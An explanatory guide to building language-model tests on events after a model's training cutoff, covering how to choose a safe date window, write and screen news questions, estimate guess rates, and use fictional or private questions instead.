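Claude Opus 4.5 has a reported cutoff of August 2025, but Pęzik and colleagues detect the drop in its scores in January 2025. Its monthly average declines gradually, from 1.50 in December to 1.09 in January, 0.62 in February and 0.21 in March, then partly recovers to 0.46 in April and stays close to zero from June. The model evidently learned about some events after January. If the reported cutoff is right, its training data continued well beyond the last month in which it scored noticeably above zero.

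A likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for months or years afterwards. Training data that end in August contain much less about that July than data that end a year later. But the decline isn't always gradual. Gemini 3 Pro's average fell from 1.57 in November 2024 to 0.63 in December and 0.14 in January 2025, its reported cutoff.

Reported cutoffs can also be too early. GPT-3.5's is September 2021, but PELT detected drops in both that month and April 2022. The model apparently still answered some questions about events in the seven months between, perhaps because of material added in post-training.

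Several correct answers about unpredictable events show that a model has later data, but wrong answers and abstentions do not show that it has none. A tester can therefore use dated questions to move the start of the window later, but should never use them to move it earlier.

A single correct answer does not show that a model's training data cover an event. One question was who won a tennis semi-final, which a model with no knowledge of the match can get right half the time by guessing. The grader can also make mistakes. If asked for the date of the boxer George Foreman's death in March 2025, a model might reply that he is still alive, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that the grader could give this answer a high score.

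### A rule for the start date

The model with the latest data decides when the window can open:

start of window > the latest plausible data date of any model + a margin.

For a model with a reported cutoff, the plausible date is the end of the reported month, or a later date if experiments show knowledge of later events. If the developer reports separate dates for training data and reliable knowledge, the tester should use the training data date. For a model with no reported cutoff, the plausible date is the day the developer released the exact version under test.

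The margin allows for reported dates that leave out some of the training data. GPT-3.5's seven months suggest that one or two months may not be enough. A release date is a firm limit, so it needs a much smaller margin, but a few days are still useful in case a story was circulating shortly before the tester's recorded date for the event.

Phukan and colleagues applied a looser rule in October 2026, when they studied whether AI agents with web search check for recent changes without being asked. For example, an agent asked to suggest British computer scientists who could write a book's foreword may propose Tony Hoare without noticing that he died on 5 March 2026. The test works only if the models did not learn of the change in training. The latest reported cutoff among the eight models was January 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7, so the researchers used 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from public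 office that occurred from February to June 2026.

Phukan and colleagues also assumed a January 2026 cutoff for the four models with no reported cutoff. This assumption is weak because Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and Qwen3.7-Max in May, so either could have trained on news from February or March. Under the release-date rule, the window could not have opened before June.

As a second safeguard, though, they ran each request three times with search turned off, and kept it for a given model only if the model recommended the dead person or former official every time. A model that had learned of Hoare's death would probably have failed to recommend him at least once, so they would have dropped the request for that model.

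This safeguard suits a study of search but would ruin most closed-book tests. It removes the requests that a model handles correctly without search, so the model's score without search is zero by construction. A tester who wants to measure how often a model guesses correctly or invents an answer cannot select questions by whether the model got them wrong, and so has to rely on dates alone to rule out memorised answers.

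### The window for Models A, B and C

For the three models in the earlier example, the latest plausible end date for the training data is 20 August 2026, when Model C's weights were released. With a margin of 11 days, the window opens on 1 September, and the tester, who is working in December, closes it on 30 November.

Without Model C, the window could open on 1 July, with a three-month margin after Model B's March cutoff, which would add two months of events. The test would then depend on the accuracy of two reported dates. If Model B's data ran as far past its reported cutoff as GPT-3.5's apparently did, the whole summer would be contaminated.

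Starting the window in September avoids this problem if Models A and B are also fixed versions that their developers froze before 1 September. None of the three models can then have been trained on anything from the window, whatever cutoffs their developers report. The reported cutoffs are still useful background, but the tester only has to verify that each model is the fixed version it appears to be.

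Later post-training would break the rule. Suppose that on 15 October Model B's developer trains it further on recent conversations and releases it under the same name. The developer might still report a cutoff of March 2026, because the pretraining data have not changed. Model B's training data could now cover events in September, giving it an unfair advantage over Model A in the December test.

Post-training can draw on material that is newer than the web crawl. In its public summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) lists synthetic data from other models among the training data, and says the mix may include user feedback, bug reports and data that users have allowed it to train on. Synthetic data could contain facts from after the crawl if the model that wrote it was trained on newer data, and a bug report may mention recent news.

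Developers sometimes replace a model's files after release, so if the weights are public, the tester can download a specific revision and keep it. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the tester has to request a fixed version and record its full name and the date of every run. Some version names include a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the version of GPT-4o in the first table. The default version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI lists is called gpt-6-astra, with no date, so the tester would need OpenAI's assurance that the name always refers to the same weights. Without that assurance, the latest plausible data date is the day of the test, and no window of past events is safe for that model.

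## Writing questions about events after the cutoff

Models A, B and C cannot have trained on anything that happened between 1 September and 30 November 2026. They may still answer some questions about those months correctly, because news reports are full of old facts, scheduled events and outcomes that are easy to guess. The tester has to pick facts that nobody could have known before 1 September, and word each question so that only one answer is right.

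Test builders mostly work through the same steps:

1. Collect sources with reliable dates, such as news reports or the edit history of a knowledge base, and record when each fact first became public.
2. Take one fact for each question.
3. Name people, organisations and places in full, and give a date wherever the answer depends on it.
4. Fix a single correct answer and list the variants that also count.
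5. Remove questions that ask for the same fact.
6. Have people check each question against its source and try to answer it without the source.

Scoring is simpler when each question asks for only one fact. Pęzik and colleagues rejected a candidate question for LLMLagBench that asked for both US life expectancy in 2021 and how far it had fallen since 2020. A model could have got one part right and the other wrong.

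*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives useful instructions on names and dates to the language model that writes its questions from each day's news. The model must write "InfoWars reporter Jamie White" rather than "the official", and add "as of" and the date to anything that may change. Without the date, the answer to a question about a country's defence spending would change every year.

A model can also infer from a date that the question is about something recent. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, studied when commercial models search the web. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of recent-news questions that had a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", and on 82% of those that had none. Dates probably also make models abstain more often in closed-book tests, so a tester comparing two groups of questions should put dates in both or in neither.

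The tester should list the accepted variants before running any model, because a decision made after seeing the answers can favour one of them. The tester should also check for duplicates, because many outlets report the same event, often for days. Pęzik and colleagues grouped reports by topic within each day. This brings together different outlets' versions of a story but could still split a week-long story into seven groups.

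### Questions from news reports

Pęzik and colleagues started with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025. The stories they selected had appeared in ten outlets on average, including at least one they considered reliable. DeepSeek-V3 extracted 8,415 candidate questions from the articles, and the researchers checked them all by hand and kept 1,713.

They give examples of accepted and rejected candidates. The reasons in the last column are inferred from their general criteria.

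| Candidate question | Decision | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| The date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 | Rejected | The holiday always falls on 5 May |
| The date of Queen Elizabeth II's funeral | Rejected | Officials had announced it days before |
| The winner of the 2021 Grand National, from a report in April 2022 | Rejected | The result was a year old |
| The name of a basketball coach "highlighted in the article" | Rejected | The model cannot see the article |
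| The date on which Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive | Accepted | The announcement came as a surprise |
| What Arthur Conan Doyle was doing at the time of the 1921 census | Accepted | The census records became public only in 2022 |

The Conan Doyle question is a good example of asking about an old fact that was newly public, but it may still be too easy. The answer is that he appeared to be holding a séance, which a model could guess from his interest in spiritualism.

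### Questions from changes in a knowledge base

Wu and colleagues built AntiLeakBench from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as three-part claims. One claim links Lionel Messi (the subject) to Inter Miami (the object) through the relation "member of sports team". Many claims also have a start date and an end date. The workflow is as follows:

1. The researchers chose relations by hand, mainly from sport, politics and entertainment, and wrote a question template for each.
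2. A program puts all claims with the same subject and relation in order of start date. If a claim with a new object starts after the model's cutoff, the program treats it as new knowledge. It skips cases where the object is the same as before, such as a player who returns to his old club.
3. The program finds a version of the relevant Wikipedia page from after the change and checks that its summary names both the subject and the object.
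4. It fills in the template ("What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?") and accepts every name that Wikidata lists for the answer, such as Inter Miami, Inter Miami CF and Club Internacional de Fútbol Miami.

Nobody has to write or edit individual questions. Three graduate students checked 100 of the simple questions and judged 96.7% of the answers correct.

This method has two advantages over writing questions from news. The data includes the accepted variants of each answer, and every answer has changed since the cutoff, so a model that repeats the last thing it learned will be wrong. However, news questions cover a much wider range of facts, including one-off events that no database records.

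The templates also cause problems. The Messi question has no date, so its answer will be wrong after his next transfer. Wu and colleagues also write questions that chain several facts together, such as one about the citizenship of the head coach of an American football player's team. The answer is the United States, which a model could give without knowing the player, the team or the coach.

Most models did worse on changes after their cutoffs, even though they receive the Wikipedia article with each question. In the multiple-choice version, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, and it chose the outdated option more often. In the version without options, GPT-4o mini's scores were stable until its reported cutoff of October 2023 and then declined. Some other models' scores began to decline before their cutoffs, as Claude Opus 4.5's did in LLMLagBench.

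Wu and colleagues attribute the higher scores on earlier changes to contamination. Exposure to the facts is a better description, since they generated the questions in August 2024 or later and the models could hardly have trained on them. What a model had learned agreed with the article for earlier changes but conflicted with it for later ones, where the model sometimes answered from what it had learned instead of from the article.

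### Is AntiLeakBench "strictly contamination-free"?

Wu and colleagues call their questions "strictly contamination-free" because the changes happened after the models' cutoffs. That claim depends on the cutoff dates being right. The researchers had to estimate the dates for three of the 12 models (Mistral-7B, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and relied on reported dates for the rest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers do not report cutoffs for this purpose and that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the stated date.

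Counting only changes after each model's release would have been a much stricter standard. The five oldest models came out between July and September 2023, and their test covered changes during 2022, so every "post-cutoff" change happened at least six months before their release. GPT-4o mini came out in July 2024, nine months after its reported cutoff, and most of its post-cutoff questions concern changes in those nine months.

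The drop in scores suggests that the models mostly had not trained on the changes, but a few facts they had trained on would be hard to notice in an average.

A change can also be public before it takes effect. Alexander Stubb became president of Finland on 1 March 2024, but he had won the election in February. Training data that runs to the end of February could therefore include the result, even though Wikidata's start date for his presidency falls after the cutoff.

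### How a late event can still be answerable

In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common the problem is. They collected 901 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined in the last three months of 2025. Six models wrote a fact-checking article about each claim from memory, and the researchers compared the evidence in these articles with that in the human ones. Depending on the model, the evidence was similar enough to meet all three of the researchers' thresholds for between 17% and 29% of the claims.

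The lower figure is for GPT-5.2, whose reported cutoff is August 2025. The higher is for Qwen3.5, which has no reported cutoff and may have been trained on some of the late-2025 articles. The measure is rough, since two of the thresholds matched human judgements on only 76% and 82% of a sample. He and colleagues call the claims that passed "potentially contaminated", but most of their examples are old facts in new articles.

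A question about a late event can be answerable for several reasons:

- Someone had scheduled or announced the event. Pathirage and Srijomkwan have a question about the premiere of the second season of the television series *Landman*, a date that broadcasters normally publish well in advance. A better question would ask for something that the announcement could not have contained.
- The incumbent stayed, or nothing else changed. FreshQA, an older test, keeps the same 600 questions and updates the answers. When Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, gave it to seven models without internet access, they answered 55% to 74% correctly. Even on the questions with fast-changing answers, they managed 34% to 47%.
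- Few answers are possible. Zhang and colleagues asked which US agency had attacked a dock in Venezuela. Many leading models named the CIA, correctly, because it has a long history of covert operations abroad.
- The question gives the answer away. One of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's questions asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Indian markets quote gold by the 10 grams and silver by the kilogram.
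- The article reports something older. A claim that He and colleagues collected in December 2025 was about an English town that cancelled its New Year fireworks for the sake of a walrus, which happened in 2022.
- The answer follows from older facts. Another claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. A model can reject this because he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30.

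A question with a recent date in it can still be about an old fact. Li and colleagues' system generated a question about how many strains of the virus updated HPV vaccines protected against "as of March 22, 2025", although the answer had been the same for years. It also generated one about when Pope Francis had part of a lung removed (1957), because articles about his 2025 illness mentioned the operation. Li and colleagues list the first question as a reject but present the second as an ordinary example of the system's output.

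### What happened in "Confident Fools"

Pathirage and Srijomkwan's study shows how much these problems can raise scores. They took articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025 and had GPT-4o mini reduce each to one factual statement. The model paraphrased the statement, chose a keyword from it as the answer, and wrote a question with three wrong options. The researchers added a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer". They used 200 of these questions alongside 200 on well-known facts.

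Without search, five commercial models answered between 19% and 39% of the news questions correctly. When they chose one of the four answers instead of abstaining, they were right 69% to 79% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They presumably answered the easiest questions and abstained on the rest, so the second range is a poor guide to their accuracy on the whole test. But even with abstentions counted as wrong, GPT-5 mini scored 37%, although the version tested dates from 7 August 2025 and cannot have trained on November's news.

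Pathirage and Srijomkwan acknowledge that earlier coverage may have foreshadowed some of the events and that models could answer other questions by eliminating options, but they do not estimate how much each contributed. Doing so would require tracing each fact to its first publication and rerunning the questions without the options.

Li and colleagues tested models on the same facts with and without answer options, using news from 22 March 2025. GPT-4o scored 60% with four options and 18% without. Across all the models tested, scores ranged from 27% to 60% with options and from 3% to 18% without. These results suggest that offering options greatly affects scores, so a post-cutoff test should ask for a short written answer unless there is a strong reason to offer options.

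### Estimating the guess rate

Even careful selection will leave some questions that a model can guess. The tester can measure the guess rate by running the finished set on models whose weights were fixed before the first event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that the vast majority of providers do not change a version's weights after release, but that a system prompt can contain later information. The tester should use the same prompt as in the main test and turn off any search tool.

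Using several models is best because they differ in how readily they guess. Pęzik and colleagues compared Mistral Small with PLLuM, a version of it with further training. PLLuM earned full marks on 20 of 252 questions (7.9%) about events after its cutoff, though some of those marks may have been grading errors. The original Mistral Small declined nearly every question about 2025 and got all 15 that it attempted wrong, so a tester who used only that model would have put the guess rate at zero.

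In the example with Models A, B and C, no older model is necessary. All three have weights from before the window, so their own correct answers already give their guess rates. Older models become useful if the tester later runs the same questions on a new model whose training data may reach into the window. Suppose the new model knows a share k of the facts and guesses the others correctly at a rate g. Its expected score is

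s = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (s − g) / (1 − g).

If the new model scores 30% and older models score 5% by guessing, the tester would estimate that the new model knows 26% of the facts. But newer models are probably better at guessing. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model with more recent knowledge will predict better wherever recent trends matter. If the new model's true guess rate is 10%, it knows only 22% of the facts. The tester should therefore use the most recent models that are still too old to know the facts, and treat their guess rate as a likely underestimate of the new model's. Telling the new model to ignore what it knows will not solve this, as the forecasting results in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* showed.

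### Why not delete every question that a model gets right?

One remedy is to delete the guessable questions, which suits tests of searching. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a test of search agents, has such a rule for its yearly updates. The most advanced models of the day answer each question without web tools, and the test's builders remove any question that most of the models get right. Phukan and colleagues used a similar safeguard.

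Deleting the questions that an older model answered correctly distorts a test of guessing or invented answers. Suppose a set has 100 questions about elections, the favourite won 80 of them, and the older model always names the favourite. Deleting the questions it got right leaves 20 upsets. Any other model that always names the favourite will then score 0%, which suggests no knowledge of politics, although it would have scored 80% on the original set.

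Deletion also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck, but this doesn't make the remaining questions harder. If every model has an independent 5% chance of answering each of 600 questions correctly, deleting the 30 or so that one model got right reduces that model's score to zero, but the next model still has a 5% chance on each remaining question.

The tester can re-examine a question because the model answered it correctly. The reviewers should delete it only for a reason they wrote down in advance, such as an earlier announcement, and they should apply the same rules to questions the model got wrong. Otherwise, the set will lose more expected outcomes than surprises. After the review, the tester estimates the guess rate again with models that were not used in it.

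### Questions written by a language model

Language models make it cheap to write questions. Li and colleagues generated and checked 2,350 questions from one day's news for $4.21. When people reviewed 200 questions from a later day, they found 92% clear, but only 66% both clear and based on new information. The automatic check can't have helped much to remove questions based on old information, because its prompt covers references to the article, missing dates, unnamed people and ambiguous wording, but not whether the fact is new.

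People also found it hard to judge whether a question was new. The four reviewers each read about 60 questions, and the number they marked as old ranged from 4 to 26. One reviewer wondered whether a bill was new if it had been public since May but reached the news only when it came to a vote. A written rule would help, such as rejecting any question whose answer a search can find in a document from before the window.

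Pathirage and Srijomkwan had nobody check their questions, and they report several faults:

- The statement behind the *Landman* question gave the date as Sunday, 18 November 2025, which was a Tuesday.
- Some questions referred to "the article" without identifying it.
- Another question asked when a share had reached its highest price of the past year, and the answer was certain to be right only on the day of publication.

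An automatic check of each question's relevance to its source gave 190 of the 200 questions the top score, so it removed almost none. The two best models still declined to answer about 12% of the questions after searching the web, probably in part because some questions were faulty.

Wrong options written by a model may also be easy to eliminate, and the model can put clues in the question because it has seen the answer. Rewording questions may make it harder to compare scores on events from before and after the cutoff.

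### An automated pipeline and how soon its questions go stale

Zhang and colleagues describe a recent pipeline with more safeguards. It starts from Wikipedia's daily list of current events and searches about 100 approved news outlets for articles from 3 days before each event to 11 days after it. It finds an average of 5.3 relevant articles per event. GPT-5.1 reads them, drafts several questions that each require more than one article, and picks the best. The model then answers the question again from the articles, and the pipeline drops the question if the two answers differ. In the last automatic step, GPT-5.1 checks the question against a reworded copy of the rules.

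One of the researchers still rejected about 15% of the questions that passed all these checks. An outside reviewer rejected 19% of a sample of 100, and the two reviewers agreed on 92% of the sample. A model that checks its own work can repeat its mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues chose this arrangement because other models often failed to find the right answer in the articles, so using them as checkers would have removed too many hard questions.

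Without search, models correctly answered between 3.5% (Qwen3 8B) and 21.5% (GPT-5.2) of the human-checked questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute these correct answers to reasoning from general knowledge, as with the CIA, but some could also come from recall. The rules required GPT-5.1 to avoid questions answerable from knowledge before January 2025. GPT-5.2's reported cutoff is seven months later, so a question about a fact from spring 2025 could have passed the check even if GPT-5.2 had learned that fact in training.

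Each release costs about $700, and the researchers plan one every quarter. In the first release, the test questions concern events from November and December 2025, the validation questions come from October, and older questions form a training set for other developers. A test question may therefore later appear in a published training set.

The test questions quickly became outdated. Zhang and colleagues published them in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has a reported cutoff of 30 April 2026, less than five months after the last event they cover. That model may have trained on both the events and the questions.

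Other tests follow different schedules. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence for claims of record performance, says that LiveBench replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, so the whole set changes in roughly six months. Most of the questions are therefore the same from one month to the next, and some may be older than a new model's cutoff. Reporting a separate score for the questions added each month would show any difference between results on older and newer questions. *EvoBrowseComp* describes a plan to update its questions once a year, because suitable new facts are scarce and the questions are expensive to make. Given the dates above, a set updated yearly could be out of date for much of the year.

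A tester who needs a post-cutoff set only once can avoid the problem by running the models before publishing anything.

### From 3,000 candidates to 620 questions

For Models A, B and C, suppose the tester uses a language model to draft 3,000 candidate questions from news reports published in the window. Two people then review the questions, using the list of reasons why a model may be able to answer a question about a late event.

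| Stage | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts from news reports | | 3,000 |
| Repeats of the same question | 700 | 2,300 |
| Answers that were already public or are easy to guess | 1,050 | 1,250 |
| Unclear wording, several possible answers or a wrong answer key | 310 | 940 |
| Events with only one question left, and surplus questions about other events | 320 | 620 |

The result is 620 questions, two for each of 310 events. The tester has kept about a fifth of the drafts, much as Pęzik and colleagues did. If more than two good questions about an event remain, the tester picks two at random, so that no model's answers influence the choice.

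The two questions must ask for different facts, and neither may reveal the other's answer. If a company replaced its chief executive on 14 October, one question could ask for the successor's name and the other for the number of jobs the company cut that day. The question about job cuts should give the company and the date but not the new chief executive's name. The tester also records an event number with each question, because a model that can guess one answer about an event may be more likely to guess the other.

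## Alternatives to using recent events

Sometimes no news is certain to be more recent than a model's training data, for example because the model came out last week or its provider keeps updating it. A tester can then invent facts, write private questions about old facts, or tell the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. Invented facts and private questions sometimes work better than recent news, but telling the model to assume an earlier date is a poor substitute for a real training cutoff.

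### Fictional news in NeoQA

Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used fiction in *NeoQA* because questions about real news become less useful as tests over time. They gave GPT-4 Turbo weekly multiple-choice news quizzes without any documents, and it did better on the older quizzes.

NeoQA replaces the news with 15 invented timelines of ten events each. GPT-4o wrote all of the text, as follows:

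1. It expanded a one-sentence summary of an event into 20 to 30 single-sentence facts.
2. It invented the people, companies and places involved, and kept a record of them that it updated after every event. The researchers compared the names with Wikipedia to avoid well-known real ones.
3. It proposed several next events that could not all happen, and the researchers' program picked one at random.
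4. It wrote 12 news articles about each event, in four editorial styles, each covering a different selection of the facts.
5. It wrote questions that mostly require two facts, often from different events.

The random choice matters because GPT-4o might otherwise retell a real scandal with the names changed, and a model that had memorised the scandal could guess the ending. In one timeline, the blogger Selvia Renek questions the transparency of a company, Amber Glaze Delights. GPT-4o suggested that the company would suspend operations for an internal audit, but a different continuation was chosen at random.

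Glockner and colleagues discarded 1,122 questions (42.5%) that GPT-4o could not answer from the facts it had used to write them. Three people then checked 350 items, and their majority verdict matched the answer key for 94% of them.

NeoQA is an open-book test about fictional news. The model receives articles and chooses from seven options, including one for questions that cannot be answered. When the researchers withheld an article containing a necessary fact, models often picked a specific answer anyway. These answers had to be guesses because the news was fictional, whereas answers about real news might have come from memory. Without the articles, the same questions could measure only guessing and abstention.

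### Training models on invented events

A tester who uses fiction to test recall must first teach it to the model. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* with 41 invented events from 2030 to 2035, including elections, typhoons and a football World Cup. They had language models create the events, using Wikidata's records of real ones as patterns. People then looked for contradictions, such as two disasters at the same place and time, and edited about 35% of the entities.

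The researchers trained three small open models on between 20 and 1,536 of the invented facts. In the main experiment, they turned 542 facts into 210 synthetic news articles and about 28,000 practice questions, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The practice questions followed fixed templates and were separate from the 1,314 test questions, which people had reworded by hand. For comparison, the researchers also supplied facts in the prompt without changing the models' weights.

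| Model | Correct after training on the facts | Correct with facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 63.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 64.9% | 57.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79.1% | 53.7% |

Only the scores after training are closed-book. They are higher overall because the trained models did better on questions about an event's consequences. Some of those questions are probably guessable, since an answer counts if it names a relevant cause and the right trend. A tester should therefore also run the untrained model on them.

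On questions about a single fact, the prompt methods averaged 90.9%. The trained models did worse, mainly because they got exact numbers wrong, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Two simpler ways of training on the same synthetic data averaged only 12.0%. Models that have seen the same facts can therefore differ by about 60 points, depending on how the developer trained them. A test on real facts could not have shown this, because the tester would not have known what each model had seen.

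Zheng and colleagues also asked 258 questions that no model could answer. Many were about further events in the 2030s and later, and others were about details such as the exact temperature during a hurricane. Before any training on the fiction, the models abstained on only 67% to 81% of these questions.

### What fiction gains and loses

A tester who invents the facts can control whether a model sees each one, how often and in what words. The tester can also train one copy of a model on articles containing the invented facts and another on the same articles plus the test questions. The difference between their scores is the effect of seeing the questions, which nobody can measure directly for real facts when the training set is undisclosed.

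This requires a model that the tester can train. Newly written fiction is still useful for a closed model that changes without notice, because it is the only source of facts certain to be missing from the training data. It is better than recent events whenever the tester needs to control which facts the model has seen, or cannot identify a period that is safely after the training data ends.

The main drawback of fictional questions is that they are less realistic. An unfamiliar name may lead a model to conclude that the thing does not exist, and a date in 2032 is an even clearer sign. *HalluHard* found that models abstain more readily on fabricated works than on obscure real ones, which suggests that fictional questions will make models look more cautious than they are.

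If fiction resembles reality too closely, a model can answer from what it already knows. *FictionalQA* (2025), a set of invented documents for studying memorisation, therefore instructs its question-writing model to avoid answers that can be deduced from real-world knowledge. Zheng and colleagues estimated the overlap with existing knowledge by counting the Wikipedia pages that mention both the subject and the object of a fact. In their dataset, 0.39% of these subject-object pairs appear together on 1,000 pages or more, compared with 38.43% in an older dataset that altered real facts, for example by moving the United Kingdom to Oceania. But they deliberately kept what is already known about scheduled events, such as the venue of a tournament, so a question about the venue would test old knowledge. From 2030, real elections and tournaments will also start to contradict the invented ones.

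Once published, fiction is as easy to train on as any other text. Glockner and colleagues point out that real news will never make their fictional dataset, NeoQA, outdated. But a developer could still train on NeoQA itself. The team released it encrypted, under a licence that forbids altered copies. Encryption keeps the text away from web crawlers until somebody posts a decrypted copy.

### Private questions about old facts

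To measure stored knowledge, for which neither fiction nor recent news will do, the tester needs private questions about older facts.

A current example is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. The company runs the models itself and publishes only a sample of the 3,000 questions, so outsiders see only the scores on the rest. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version dropped all 600 published questions from the first version, along with questions that had become too easy.

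The public sample also helps detect models that have trained on it. At launch, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models, with a correlation of 0.991. If a later model does much better on the public questions, it has probably trained on them. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, uses the same check and holds a third group of 672 questions in reserve in case the private ones leak. It cites GSM1k, a private remake of a public arithmetic test, on which several model families did up to 13% worse than on the original.

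A gap between public and private scores can reveal memorisation only if the two scores are reported separately. In the closed-book test by Cheng and colleagues, the main score is the average of a public and a private half. A model that knew 40% of the answers and had memorised the whole public half would score 100% on the public half and 40% on the private half, for a main score of 70%.

Secrecy also means trusting whoever holds the questions. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Kaggle runs the models in that test and owns the private half. Kaggle belongs to Google, whose Gemini 3 Pro ranked first. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answer key using web search and grades the responses. Three people verified each question and answer, so the key may well be sound, but an outsider who suspects that it favours Gemini can examine only the public half.

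Publishing the questions allows much more scrutiny. *SimpleQA Verified* could clean up OpenAI's trivia set because OpenAI had published it. If a private test has a random public sample and 5% of the answers in it are wrong, outsiders can infer that about 5% of the private answers are wrong too, but they can't identify or correct them.

Secrecy also doesn't guarantee that a question is new. Cheng and colleagues chose questions that reflect widespread interest among users, such as who played harmonica on the theme of the television series *The Rockford Files*. Somebody may have asked and answered that on a web page years ago, so a model could have been exposed to the question even if nothing leaked from Kaggle. Testing a closed model can also leak the questions, because the tester has to send them to the provider.

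Private questions are also fairer than questions about recent events to models with different training cutoffs. In the first version of *AA-Omniscience*, released in November 2025, fewer than 2% of the questions depended on information first published that year.

### Telling a model to ignore later events

With almost no effort, a tester can name an earlier date in the prompt and tell the model to use no information from after it. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ExAnte* with about 300 unpredictable events from 2007 to 2022. They first asked each model when each event happened, and kept only the events that it dated correctly. They then told the model that it was a week, a month or a year before the event and asked again. They counted a correct date as a leak.

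The table shows the leakage rate when the supposed date was one week before the event.

| Model | Given only the supposed date | Also told not to use later information | Asked to check its answer and redo it if necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 38.0% | 34.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% | 26.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4% | 97.7% | 20.0% |

Leaks were usually rarer when the supposed date was a year before the event. With the explicit instruction, GPT-4o's leak rate fell to 3.5%, but Gemini's was still 71.7%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may comply better.

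The questions are a little odd, because each one describes an event that supposedly has not happened. At least one published example also has the wrong date. It gives the date as 28 January 2012 and asks when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground. That happened on 13 January, so a correct answer would not be a leak. If other questions contain the same mistake, the true leak rates are lower.

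A model can have a low leakage rate and still not behave as if it were ignorant. Liu and colleagues also asked for share prices one year ahead, and counted a leak when the prediction was within 3% of the real price. The explicit instruction cut GPT-4o's leakage rate from 86.6% to 7.2%, but increased the average gap between its predictions and those of human analysts from 72 to 491. The model was therefore avoiding the true price without producing a sensible forecast.

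Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve the instruction by having the model state its supposed cutoff in a short sentence, then recall relevant facts with their years, before answering. They asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events that it could date correctly had ever occurred. With supposed cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event, the model succeeded 72.0% of the time with a plain instruction and 89.5% with the two added steps. The right answer was always "No", so a model that had simply become more likely to answer "No" would also have improved.

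The method worked less well when the later event affected the answer but did not appear in the question. On multiple-choice questions of this kind, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it to reason step by step instead lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the model brought up the later facts as it reasoned.

An instruction cannot remove knowledge from a model because it changes only the input text, not the weights or whatever they store about the event. The instruction makes some answers less likely, but the stored fact can still influence which answer the model gives. In both studies the researchers had confirmed that the models had stored the facts, so an "I don't know" indicated that the model was following the instruction rather than lacking the fact.

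A prompted cutoff cannot supply unseen facts for a closed-book test, so it is the better choice only when the tester wants to measure whether the model obeys it, for example in a historical simulation whose characters should not know the future.

Recent news remains the best source of questions for Models A, B and C, because the tester has a safe window and wants to know how often the models invent answers about real events.

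| Source of questions | Control over exposure | Realism | Cost | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent events | Good, if the window opens after every model's data end | High | Waiting for news, then writing and review | Until new models train on the events, often within a year |
| Invented facts | Complete while unpublished | Low to moderate | Writing and consistency checks, plus training for tests of recall | Until the text leaks or is published |
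| Private questions about old facts | Partial, since others may have published similar questions | High | Writing, review, secure storage and running every model | Possibly years, with a reserve in case of leaks |
| Instruction to ignore later events | Poor, since the facts stay in the weights | Real facts in an artificial situation | Almost nothing | Unlimited, but each new model needs its own check |

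## Keeping few-shot examples and their near-duplicates out of the score

Models A, B and C cannot have seen the tester's 620 questions in training, but the tester can still reveal answers in the prompt. If a few-shot example names the chief executive a company appointed on 14 October 2026, and the tester then scores the same question, a correct answer is no evidence of what the model knows or how well it guesses.

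### How much copied answers add

Suppose a test has n questions, and k of them also appear in every prompt with their answers. If the model copies those k answers perfectly and answers the others with its true accuracy p, its observed score is

(k + (n − k)p) / n.

If a model copies the answers to k demonstrations that are also among the n scored questions, its score is too high by k(1 − p)/n, where p is its true accuracy. With 600 questions, 5 demonstrations and a true accuracy of 4%, the model gets 5 answers right by copying and about 24 by guessing, for a score of 4.8%. With 100 questions, it gets 5 right by copying and about 4 by guessing, for a score of 8.8%.

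| True accuracy | Observed score, 100 questions | Observed score, 600 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8.8% | 4.8% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 40.5% |
| 80% | 81.0% | 80.2% |

The error is largest when the set is small or the true score is low, and scores on post-cutoff questions are nearly always low. A tester who expected the model to guess 4% of the answers correctly and saw a score of 8.8% might wrongly conclude that its training data included material from the period the questions cover.

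The formula also holds on average if the tester draws k new demonstrations for each question from the scored set without excluding the question being asked. Each question then has a k/n chance of appearing in its own prompt, so the model can copy about k answers over the whole test.

### Reserving a pool or leaving out one question

The safest approach is to set aside a pool of demonstrations before the test and never score them. The tester can then use the same five demonstrations from the pool in every prompt, so a reader has only five questions to check. But the result depends on which five the tester chose. If all five answers are surnames, for example, a model may give surnames where the answer key requires a full name.

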